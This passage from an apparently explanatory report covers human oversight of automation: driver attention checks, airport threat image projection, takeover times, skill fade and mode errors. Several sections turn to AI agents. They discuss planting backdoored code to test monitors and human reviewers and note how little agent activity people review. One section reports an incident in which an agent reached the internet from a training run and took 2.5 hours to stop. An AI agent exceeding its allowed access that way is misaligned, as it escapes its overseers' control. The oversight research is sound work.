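There is less evidence that drivers change their habits. NTSB cites a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025) in which drivers used a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. They triggered a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. This suggests that they were using the warning as a cue to touch the wheel, although they may have improved somewhat over time, which an average would not show. Before an earlier fatal crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla's Autopilot had been on for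 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

NTSB concluded that the Philadelphia driver probably held her phone where she did to avoid alerts. It inferred this from a photograph and an earlier alert, and nobody interviewed her about it. Still, one would expect this of a driver who had learned what the camera registers as attention.

These records cover only hands and eyes, so they don't show whether reminders help people notice hazards. Mackworth's telephone call did improve detection, which is some reason to think that a well-timed prompt can help for a while. Another option is to rely less on reminders and let the driver steer along with the automation. NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on such systems. They hold the lane less precisely, but drivers stay more engaged, presumably because they are still partly operators. The benefit is limited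 to systems that require hands on the wheel.

### Looking and understanding

A driver can look straight at a hazard and fail to recognise it. In one experiment that NTSB describes, people needed less than half a second of road video to spot a sudden hazard with 80% accuracy, but half of the clips contained one. In another, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and people given a brief look missed 57% of them. The San Antonio driver's glances lasted 0.4 seconds or less, and he was on a quiet highway where he had no reason to expect a stopped car.

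Drivers also need time to catch up after looking away from the road. Horrey and Wickens tested this in a simulator with people driving manually. After glances inside the car of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard, and they crashed more often. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. Both response times are several times longer than the glances at the road that passed BlueCruise's attention check.

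Victor and colleagues (2018) found that drivers sometimes recognize a hazard and still do nothing because they expect the car to deal with it. A camera that tracks their eyes can't detect that expectation.

Gaze is therefore better evidence of inattention than of attention. A driver who has looked away for five seconds is not monitoring the road, but one who is looking at it may not be monitoring it either. A gaze check is still useful, as long as nobody treats passing it as proof that the driver would notice a failure.

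### Planted threats at airports

The direct way to find out whether monitors notice failures is to introduce some deliberately. Ordinary operation cannot show this, because a missed failure leaves no record until it does harm, and often not even then. Deliberate tests are not possible everywhere, since nobody can block a highway with a parked car to test drivers, but they are easy to run when monitors review images, which can be altered.

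Airports have for years checked whether screeners are paying attention by using threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real bags. The screener doesn't know which bags will have one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the fake images make threats less rare, give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and produce a score. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they work again.

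Making threats more common should help, because people who seldom find one give up each search sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting a threat. They also look at fewer objects in each image, according to the eye-tracking research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

The ideal observer from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 2 and weighs misses and false alarms equally, caught only 10% of bad items when 1% of items were bad. If planted items raise that share to 5%, and the observer cannot tell them from real ones, it catches 32% of both real and planted bad items. False alarms also rise, from about 0.5 to 7 per 1,000 good items. Real screeners presumably already flag items on much weaker evidence than this observer does, since they know how much harm a missed bomb could do, so they have less to gain from planted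 items.

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fakes. This is a high rate, but some of the images were recognizable as fakes. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the altered images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners caught all of these, their hit rate on the remaining images would be 82%. Most of the flaws and unrealistic scenarios were in images of loose items in trays, where they affected 65% of the fakes, compared with 8% for bags.

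The study did not measure whether the fakes help screeners find real weapons. That would be difficult to show at any single airport because real weapons are rare, which is also why airports use fakes.

### Planting errors in AI output

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose the same kind of test for people who oversee AI agents. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work that agents do inside AI companies, and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They also suggest giving flawed proposals to the people who authorise major decisions and counting how many of the proposals those people override. Besides airports, they cite clinical laboratories, which US rules require to process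 samples whose results the regulator already knows.

Apollo has planted failures in records of agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors.

Such a test measures different things depending on where the company plants the flaws. At these companies, people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, and automated monitors select nearly all of what they review. A flaw planted at random will almost never reach a person unless a monitor flags it, so the test measures how well the whole arrangement works and reveals very little about anyone's attention. To test the reviewers, the company would have to plant flaws among the items they read.

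The check would also need a fair number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 44 of 50 scores 88%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 agent transcripts a week. If one in ten were planted, it would take ten weeks to collect 50 results for the team, and much longer for each member.

The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter. Reviewers who catch crude backdoors may still miss a capable agent's mistakes, which may look like good work. Pistillo and colleagues add that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the scores probably overstate everyday performance. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted flaws and remove any that pass review, or the test will put a backdoor into real software.

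### What review times show

Review time can mean the delay before someone deals with a problem or the time a reviewer spends on each item. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the delay, which they divide into the time from the agent's action to the automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run for another 2.5 hours. About nine-tenths of the delay came after the person began reviewing. A faster or more attentive reviewer would have made little difference unless the company had also acted sooner.

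The time spent on each item is closer to an attention check, but it has the same weakness as gaze. A reviewer who spends four seconds on a 500-line code change hasn't read it, but a recorded time of ten minutes may include time away from the screen. Faster review is not always worse, since the English mammogram readers sped up over a long session and found just as many cancers. A minimum time per item is probably worth setting only if it is so short that no careful reader could finish sooner.

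### False alarms and surveillance

A stricter check interrupts more people who are doing their job. BlueCruise treats a look through the side window as looking away from the road, although drivers should look there before changing lanes. A three-second limit will flag more of these looks than a five-second one. Drivers who get many alerts they consider wrong are likely to start dismissing correct ones too. This is a reason to prefer a rule based on accumulated glances, which can allow one long look at a blind spot and still catch the San Antonio pattern.

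Checks also create records about the people they check. Drivers have to agree to share data with Ford when they first activate BlueCruise, though owners can opt out later and keep the feature. An employee whose job includes overseeing an AI system may have no choice about a camera or a log of review times. Planted errors are less intrusive in that they test reviewers' work rather than monitor their bodies, but they require the employer to deceive its staff. Telling reviewers that tests happen, without saying when, makes the practice less deceptive.

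An organisation needs to record only group averages to decide how long shifts should be or how many agents a team can oversee. To retrain individuals, it needs scores by name, but these give anyone whose job is at stake a strong reason to learn what the fakes look like. With only 50 tests per person, the organisation would also penalise some good reviewers for bad luck. If the pass mark were 85%, a reviewer who catches 88% of errors on average would fail about one time in four.

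## Taking over: time, context and skill

When an automated system signals that it needs help, the person who responds has usually been doing something else. They have to stop, work out what is going on and regain control before the problem does harm. How well they manage depends on how much time they have, how quickly they can reconstruct the situation, and whether they can still do the task.

People who have not been controlling a process take it over more slowly, and handle it worse, than people who have. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, an early kind of AI advice program, and then made the program fail. People with poorer situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening and what would come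 next, took longer to decide once they were alone. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people probably lost awareness because they had gone from working through the problem to passively receiving the answer.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a freeway while the user watches a film. A takeover then has five steps:

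1. The car detects something it cannot handle, such as roadworks, and issues a request.
2. The user puts down the tablet and looks up.
3. The user rebuilds situation awareness by perceiving what is there (cones, a van alongside), understanding it (the lane is closing) and anticipating what comes next (the van will still be alongside when the lane ends).
4. The user makes a first deliberate input, such as braking.
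5. The user brings the car under stable control and deals with the roadworks.

These steps overlap, since a driver's hands can reach the wheel while their eyes are still searching the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers also disagree about when takeover time ends. Some measure the time until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure until the first conscious input, usually defined as steering by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

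Liang and colleagues prefer the conscious input because the time a driver needs to reach the controls barely changes between scenarios. Reaching for the controls may be close to a reflex, in which case its timing is weak evidence of whether the driver understands the road. The conscious-input measure is stricter but still imperfect, because a startled driver who jerks the wheel also passes the two-degree steering threshold.

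The design of a takeover request affects the speed and quality of a driver's response differently. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, report that beeps produce the fastest reactions, while vibration and ambient light reduce effort and improve awareness. They also cite work by Gold and colleagues in which some interfaces made drivers react sooner but act less well.

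All of these measurements start with a takeover request, which the car may never issue. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, recreated two kinds of real crash on a closed track, one on a sharp curve and one with a stationary obstacle. Neither of their two test cars issued a request, though both kinds of crash had also involved cars that gave no warning. The study is weak evidence about Level 3 cars because only two drivers took part and the cars were Level 2, so the drivers were monitors and had no right to expect a request. Still, a fallback in a car that behaved this way would have no takeover time.

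### How long people take to respond

Human takeover times vary widely. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Individual times must vary even more, since these are group averages. Four vehicle manufacturers reported another 1,143 takeovers, with means from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The manufacturers' records probably come mostly from test drivers who were already watching the road, which would make them a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

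The review identifies 23 influences on takeover time. Drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly after a mentally demanding activity. Older drivers were slower in one experiment and no slower in another. Most of the research takes place in simulators, and results from real cars can differ substantially.

Drivers who are given more time to take over generally respond later. An experiment that gives them 30 seconds therefore partly measures how long they choose to take, so a designer can't treat the result as the time they need.

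Takeover times are also right-skewed. Most people respond within a few seconds of one another, but a minority take much longer, and no one can be faster by the same margin to offset them. The average therefore doesn't show how long the slowest people take, and they are the most likely to crash.

### Setting the time budget by the slowest people

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a convenient model of such times. Suppose the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.5. The mean is then 2.5 × e^(0.5²/2), or about 2.8 seconds. The share of people who miss a time budget of b seconds is:

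P(T > b) = 1 − Φ( ln(b / 2.5) / 0.5 )

Here T is the takeover time and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For a five-second budget, ln(5 / 2.5) / 0.5 is 1.39, and about 8% of the curve lies above that.

However, a first input just before the budget runs out is little use, because the driver still has to avoid the hazard. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment that varied the time remaining after the takeover. Drivers needed at least four seconds to keep collisions below the rate the researchers had set as acceptable. The right-hand column applies that figure to the same distribution.

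| Time budget | Share with no input before it runs out | Share with less than four seconds left after their first input |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 8% | 97% |
| 7 seconds | 2% | 36% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 4% |
| 12 seconds | 0.1% | 1% |

Five seconds is well above the mean of 2.8 seconds, but one person in twelve would still miss it, and almost everyone else would have too little time left to steer around anything. The right-hand column shows why a budget needs to cover the whole response, but it is only an illustration, because the four-second requirement comes from one experiment and would change with the speed and the manoeuvre.

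The spread of takeover times matters as much as the average, so two groups of drivers with almost the same average could need quite different time budgets. If the log standard deviation were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the mean would rise only from 2.8 to 3.2 seconds, but the share of drivers missing a seven-second budget would rise from 2% to 7%.

Designers should therefore decide what takeover failure rate they can accept, then calculate how much time to allow. In the example, keeping failures below one in a thousand requires 11.7 seconds, not counting time for the manoeuvre.

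The slow tail is also the hardest part to measure. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, studied 160 simulator takeovers, four by each of 40 drivers. If 160 takeovers followed the distribution above, there would be about a 64% chance that none took longer than ten seconds. A manufacturer that sold 100,000 cars and issued one request in each would expect about 280 drivers to take that long.

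### When more time stops helping

Researchers have most often given distracted drivers seven seconds to take over from the automation. Liang and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this is too short. In one, drivers still had poor situation awareness, and the other suggests that most drivers may need longer in real takeovers. Recommended times range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers have different goals. One team wanted takeovers to be both safe and efficient and accepted ten seconds, while older participants in another experiment preferred 45 seconds over 15.

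Experiments that Gruden and colleagues summarise show a similar conflict. Drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, so reaction speed is a poor guide to how much warning they need. Another team found that situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then getting worse once it is needlessly long. The proposal is qualitative, and they want others to test it. A budget that is too short can cause a collision, whereas one that is too long mostly makes the takeover inefficient and uncomfortable, while its safety and quality stay high. The main safety worry with a long budget is that a driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. When the right budget is uncertain, these risks are a reason to err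 towards a longer one and to tell the driver why the request has come.

The car can't always give the driver more time, though. At 110 km/h it covers 214 metres in seven seconds and 367 metres in twelve, so to give a longer warning it must detect the problem from farther away. That is easy when the problem is a freeway exit on its map, but a mattress in the road is hard to detect from that far. Slowing down helps, because at 80 km/h the car takes 9.6 seconds to cover the same 214 metres.

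Liang and colleagues suggest adapting the time budget to the driver. The car would predict the driver's takeover time, perhaps from gaze and posture, and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, recommended budgets left an average buffer of six seconds beyond a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The buffer would also have to allow for prediction errors, which will matter most for the slow drivers the method is meant to protect.

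### Control after the first input

Much of the variation between drivers comes after they have responded to the request to take over. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* splits each of 540 takeovers into the time before the driver pressed a button to take over and the time from then until the driver regained control. Drivers took between 1.95 and 5.55 seconds to press the button (mean 3.12). They then took between 0.05 and 21.20 seconds to regain control (mean 3.89), so an experiment that measured only the time to the button press would have missed nearly all of the longest delays.

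Gruden and colleagues combined two simulator experiments in which drivers took over repeatedly on city roads. Speed and weaving settled after eight to ten seconds, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. The warnings in the studies they reviewed averaged six seconds. With that much warning, a driver would typically reach the hazard before their driving had settled.

Other studies found longer recoveries. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt fully in control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane, and that this continued for over five minutes. The measures are too different to average, since a driver may hold a steady speed while still feeling shaken, or have a raised heart rate without driving badly.

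What people were doing before the request also affects their recovery. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment in which a mentally demanding activity delayed the lane change needed to resolve the situation, and a visually demanding one made steering less steady afterwards. Evidence on the length of the automated drive is mixed. One team found that people's eye movements were slower after 20 minutes of automation than after five, but that they took over equally well. Another found that longer periods led to worse takeovers.

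Individual ability matters too. According to *Highly automated driving*, working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds, was the best predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. The importance of working memory fits the third step of the takeover, in which the driver has to build a picture of the road from several quick looks. Surprisingly, drivers who were better at suppressing automatic responses had a higher risk of colliding.

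Some drivers in an earlier experiment by Gruden and colleagues pressed the brake and then did nothing else to prevent the crash, yet they had taken over by the usual definition. Some researchers recommend that the car stop by itself, without asking the driver to take over, in situations where drivers can almost never regain stable control.

### Waking a fallback

A fallback who doesn't have to watch may fall asleep. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied 24 people who napped in a simulator while the car drove itself. On separate drives, they had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep. The seat then returned upright, a voice asked them to take over, and they had 30 seconds before the car stopped.

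People who have just woken experience sleep inertia, a period of sleepiness and impaired thinking. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, drivers made more errors after waking from moderately deep or deep sleep than when they were already awake. The length of the nap made little difference. Takeover times rose most after the lightest sleep, and the increase after deeper sleep was not statistically significant. Takeover times therefore could not be used to identify the people who went on to drive worst.

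After deeper sleep, people's brain activity still showed the slow waves typical of sleep, but their heart rate was higher than that of people who had stayed awake. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that the stress of having to act while half asleep raised it. A car's monitoring system that measures alertness by heart rate alone might therefore classify a groggy driver as ready to take over.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary nap. Participants slept only about four hours the night before, as instructed, and drove in the evening. The comparison drive also lasted only five minutes and always came before the nap.

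Aviation guidance recommends that pilots wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On a 2011 Air Canada flight, a first officer resumed work less than a minute after waking, and investigators identified sleep inertia as the main cause of an incident that injured seven passengers. A car could give 15 minutes' notice of the end of a freeway but not of a crash ahead. It seems reasonable to let a fallback sleep only if the system can reach a safe state without them, as a Level 4 car must. The same caution applies to an engineer woken by an AI agent's alert, although the engineer can take a few minutes to wake up before acting.

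### Taking over from an AI agent

A coding agent seldom needs an answer within seconds, but the person taking over has far more to find out than someone taking over a car, who can see the road ahead. Suppose a developer comes back from email to an alert that the agent, after three hours and changes to 60 files, can't get a test to pass. The developer has to work out what the agent was trying to do, which changes it made for that purpose, what it has already tried and whether the failing test is the real problem.

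Programmers need time to regain context even on their own work. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber (2011) analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmers started editing code within a minute of coming back in only about 10% of the sessions. They usually looked through several parts of the program first. Someone taking over from an agent never had the context, so they will probably need longer, though the agent's code may be tidier than their own.

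The slowest takeovers would also take longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the median time to a sound first change were 20 minutes and the log standard deviation were 1. About 14% of takeovers would then take more than an hour and 4% more than two hours, so a team with a 20-minute median could still leave a system unattended for two hours. Delays would be longer still when the person taking over was in a meeting, on a train or asleep.

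Time to first input is an even poorer measure of takeover here than in a car, because a developer can click "retry" within five seconds without having understood anything. A better endpoint is when they can correctly predict what their next change will do. An organisation could test this in a drill by asking developers to explain the fault before they fix it.

An agent can help a developer take over faster by summarising its goal, its finished and unfinished steps, and why it stopped. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, its summary will probably contain the same misunderstanding. The developer also needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent's account, such as the commands it ran, the files it changed and the last version that passed every test.

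An agent that can wait safely gives the developer as much time as they need. Making it safe for the agent to wait will often help more than trying to make people faster, because it works for the slowest person too.

### Stopping a system and taking over its task

Stopping a system can be quick even when taking over its work is slow. OpenAI has built a central system for tracking and stopping the models that run across its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI also designed it so that the output stops if the control system itself goes down.

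The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides, so they don't include the time it takes to detect a problem, find the right person and reach a decision. In the OpenAI incident with the 2.5-hour delay, an agent had reached the internet from a training run. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had expected the run to stop automatically, but staff had to end it by hand. A faster switch shortens only the delay between a decision and its effect, so its value depends on how quickly someone decides.

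In that incident, it was enough to stop the agent because nobody had to finish its work. Other jobs still have to be completed after the agent stops. For example, an agent converting a company's customer records to a new format might start to corrupt them. Even if someone halts it in 35 seconds, the team may then need an hour to identify the damaged records, a day to restore them, and a week to complete the conversion by hand. Meanwhile, customers may not be able to log in.

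A hospital that used an agent to assign beds would face this problem more acutely. It could switch the agent off at once, but patients would keep arriving, and staff would have to know which beds were free and how to assign them without help. An organisation that counts everyone with access to the stop button as a fallback confuses the ability to contain the harm an agent does with the ability to do its job.

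For work that can't wait, the relevant time is how long people take to start doing the essential parts of the task adequately. An organisation can measure this by switching the system off in a planned exercise, while keeping it ready to resume if people struggle.

### Whether skills fade

More time won't help a fallback who no longer knows how to do the task. Bainbridge predicted that manual skill would fade with disuse, but research on airline pilots suggests that some parts of it last much better than others.

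In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

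Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that actively following the flight helps preserve the skill, but it could also be that weaker pilots find it harder to stay engaged. The researchers tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores for comparison, so they couldn't show directly how much skill anyone had lost. These pilots had also learned to fly before relying on automation, and people who learn with the automation on may have less skill to retain.

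The best-known evidence of skill loss from modern AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those without AI in the three months after.

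The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This result is worrying, but the study's design can't establish that the AI caused the decline. The study didn't randomly assign endoscopists to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. The centres' total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so fatigue or haste may have contributed.

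The examinations that used AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the endoscopists had achieved without AI before the tool was introduced. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, one would expect the tool to make up for it. The patients may have had fewer adenomas in the second period, or the heavier workload may have hurt examinations both with and without AI. Deskilling could still explain both lower rates, because the tool marks only what the endoscopist brings into view, so a less careful search would find fewer adenomas even with AI.

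Even if using AI did reduce detection, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The endoscopists may instead have grown used to the tool's prompts and become less attentive on days without it. Inattention would be easier to reverse than lost skill, but just as bad for the patients examined in the meantime.

AI can prevent people who are still learning from developing the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz that everyone then took without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the unassisted group 67%. The assisted group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

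The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is what a fallback usually has to do when a coding agent gets stuck. Programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to solve them, which may be how they learned. Random assignment makes the causal claim much stronger than in the colonoscopy study. But the study was one short session followed immediately by a quiz, so it can't show whether the gap would last or whether experienced programmers would lose what they already know.

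How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it about concepts, or made sure they understood the code it produced, averaged 65% or more. Only a few people followed each pattern, and they chose it themselves, so the more curious or capable programmers may just have asked better questions.

### What practice preserves

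The usual remedy is regular practice without the automation, but there is little evidence for any particular amount. The pilots' basic handling held up with little recent practice, so occasional sessions may be enough for well-learned physical skills. Their mental skills held up less well, so a pilot who practises only steering, while a map still shows the aircraft's position, is practising the skill that seems to need it least.

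In the colonoscopy study, endoscopists still did 47% of their examinations without the AI tool after it was introduced, but detection in those examinations fell. If the AI caused the fall, alternating between aided and unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Otherwise, the study provides little evidence about whether unaided practice preserves skill.

None of these researchers randomly assigned experienced people to different amounts of unaided practice, so nobody can derive a practice schedule from their results. An organisation that depends on fallbacks could start by recording how well they do the task before the AI is introduced, then test them without it every few months. A useful test for the developer would be to diagnose a fault in the agent's code with the agent switched off, because an alert will require the developer to do that rather than write a new function by hand.

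## Losing track of who is in control

A skilled fallback with plenty of time will still fail if they don't know that control has passed to them. People who are wrong about which mode a system is in often also misunderstand what their own job is.

A mode error is an action that would be correct in one mode but is carried out while the system is in another. Suppose a driver sees slower traffic ahead and leaves the braking to the car. That works if adaptive cruise control is on, but not if the driver switched it off a minute ago by brushing the brake pedal. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, stress that a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action has different effects in different modes. The result is often an automation surprise, in which the system does something the person did not expect.

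### How modes change

An engineer can describe such a system as a set of modes and a list of transitions between them, each with a trigger. The person can trigger a transition, as when a driver presses a button to switch on lane keeping. The system can also trigger one itself, as when an autopilot reaches the altitude a pilot entered earlier and stops climbing. Other transitions are triggered by outside conditions, as when the lane markings disappear and a car stops steering but keeps controlling its speed.

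People seldom miss a mode change they meant to make, because pressing the button reminds them to check the result. They get no such reminder when the system or the surroundings trigger the change, so they may go on believing the system is in the old mode until they notice a display, a sound or odd behaviour. If a system changes mode by itself four times a day and its user has an independent 90% chance of noticing each change, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With 20 changes a day, it is 88%.

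Older automation changed mode only when an operator acted, so an operator who had lost track of the mode could cause trouble only by doing something. Sarter and Woods observed that with newer systems, an operator can also cause trouble by failing to step in.

People can also trigger a mode change by accident while doing something else. Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had previously entered. In that phase of flight, this also started a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle, and the automation lowered the nose to hold the selected speed and ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise he was within those 200 feet, so he had no reason to look for a mode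 change. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

### What airline pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated trip designed to test mode awareness. During an aborted takeoff, 65% of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four of the 20 handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four said he was just following the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

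Later, air traffic control told the pilots to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to do this, and 14 believed in at least one inappropriate method that could have delayed them. Some pilots also entered a new target without activating a mode that would act on it, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods contrast this with talking to a colleague, who would understand that a new target is something to aim for.

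Pilots look at the mode display when they expect a change rather than watching it continuously, so they have to be able to predict changes. Only five of the 20 pilots knew when the display should show that the go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing, was available.

The study used rare, hurried situations in which mode problems were likely, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary flights. But the participants were trained professionals, and a few could describe the modes correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge during the takeoff, so explaining the modes to people may not be enough.

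### The role assigned and the role believed

A mode error becomes role confusion when the two modes give the person different roles. The rows of this table show the person's actual role, and the columns show the role they believe they have.

| Assigned role | Believes they are the operator | Believes they are the monitor | Believes they are the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The belief is correct. | Nobody is performing the task. The person is watching, so they may soon notice. | Nobody is performing the task or watching it. Harm can follow within seconds. |
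| Monitor | The person and the system both try to control the task, and the person may override a correct action. | The belief is correct. | The system performs the task and nobody watches. Failures that the system does not detect go unnoticed. |
| Fallback | The person takes control, or tries to, when there is no need. | The person watches unnecessarily. This is tiring, but may catch some failures. | The belief is correct. |

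The dangerous mismatches are in the upper right, where people think they have less to do than they do. Those in the lower left mostly waste effort, although two controllers working against each other can also cause an accident.

Over the life of a system, the worst mismatch is a monitor who believes they are a fallback. The system works well on nearly every occasion, and each uneventful day seems to confirm that nobody needs to watch, so the monitor can go on for months without noticing the mistake. It may come to light only through the failure that the monitor was supposed to catch. An operator who believes they are a fallback is in a worse position for the first few seconds, but that mistake soon becomes obvious, though perhaps too late, because a car that nobody is steering leaves its lane.

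### Drivers whose cars have several levels of automation

In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) had 16 people drive a modified Volvo on a public highway in Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and an imitation of Level 3 in which a hidden driver in the back seat took control. The participants had heard beforehand what each mode required of them.

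Five of the 16 took their hands off the wheel or let them hover beside it during Level 2, which required hands on the wheel. Three kept their hands on the wheel during Level 3, when they could have let go. One of the three said he was still trying to work out how the two systems differed. Three people were unsure which mode they were in after the car asked them to take over from Level 3. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, as it had before, but it had switched to fully manual driving. In the table's terms, these two were operators who may have thought they were monitors.

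All three were confused only at their first takeover request, which suggests that some of these errors fade with experience. But three people repeatedly switched off Level 2 by accident with a pedal, and some did not understand why it had happened.

It is hard to tell from drivers' hand positions which level of automation they thought was active. Kim and colleagues point out that the drivers who let go of the wheel in Level 2 might have mistaken it for Level 3, misunderstood their instructions or simply wanted to test the steering. The study also had no group that used only one level of automation, but Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues that did. In that experiment, people who alternated between partial and conditional automation made more mode errors than people who had only partial automation.

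Mode errors also happen in cars without Level 3. *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* by Wilson and colleagues (2020) observed 21 drivers using a partially automated car on a public highway. According to Kim and colleagues, some of them thought the automation was on when it was off, and drivers often learned of a mode change from the car's speed. They realised they were driving themselves when the car did not slow down as they expected.

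Some owners don't know which automation their car has. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard, according to a catalogue of models. About 17% said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29% said it had no lane keeping. A driver who doesn't know that their car has a feature won't look for signs that it has switched on.

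### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

At 5:24 a.m. on August 21, 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured. The crew had lost track of which station controlled steering and believed they had lost steering altogether, but the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) concluded that it was available the whole time.

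The helmsman had been controlling both steering and engines from a station called the helm. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to do both in a strong current and ordered the crew to move engine control to the lee helm, the station next to the helm. The timeline below combines Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* with Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

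| Time | Station controlling the steering | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5:19 | Helm | The captain orders the crew to split steering and engine control. |
| About 5:20 | Helm | The crew moves control of the left engine to the lee helm. The right engine's control stays at the helm. |
| 5:20:39 | Lee helm | A sailor moves the steering to the lee helm by mistake. The rudder goes from 3 degrees right to the centre, and the ship begins to drift left. |
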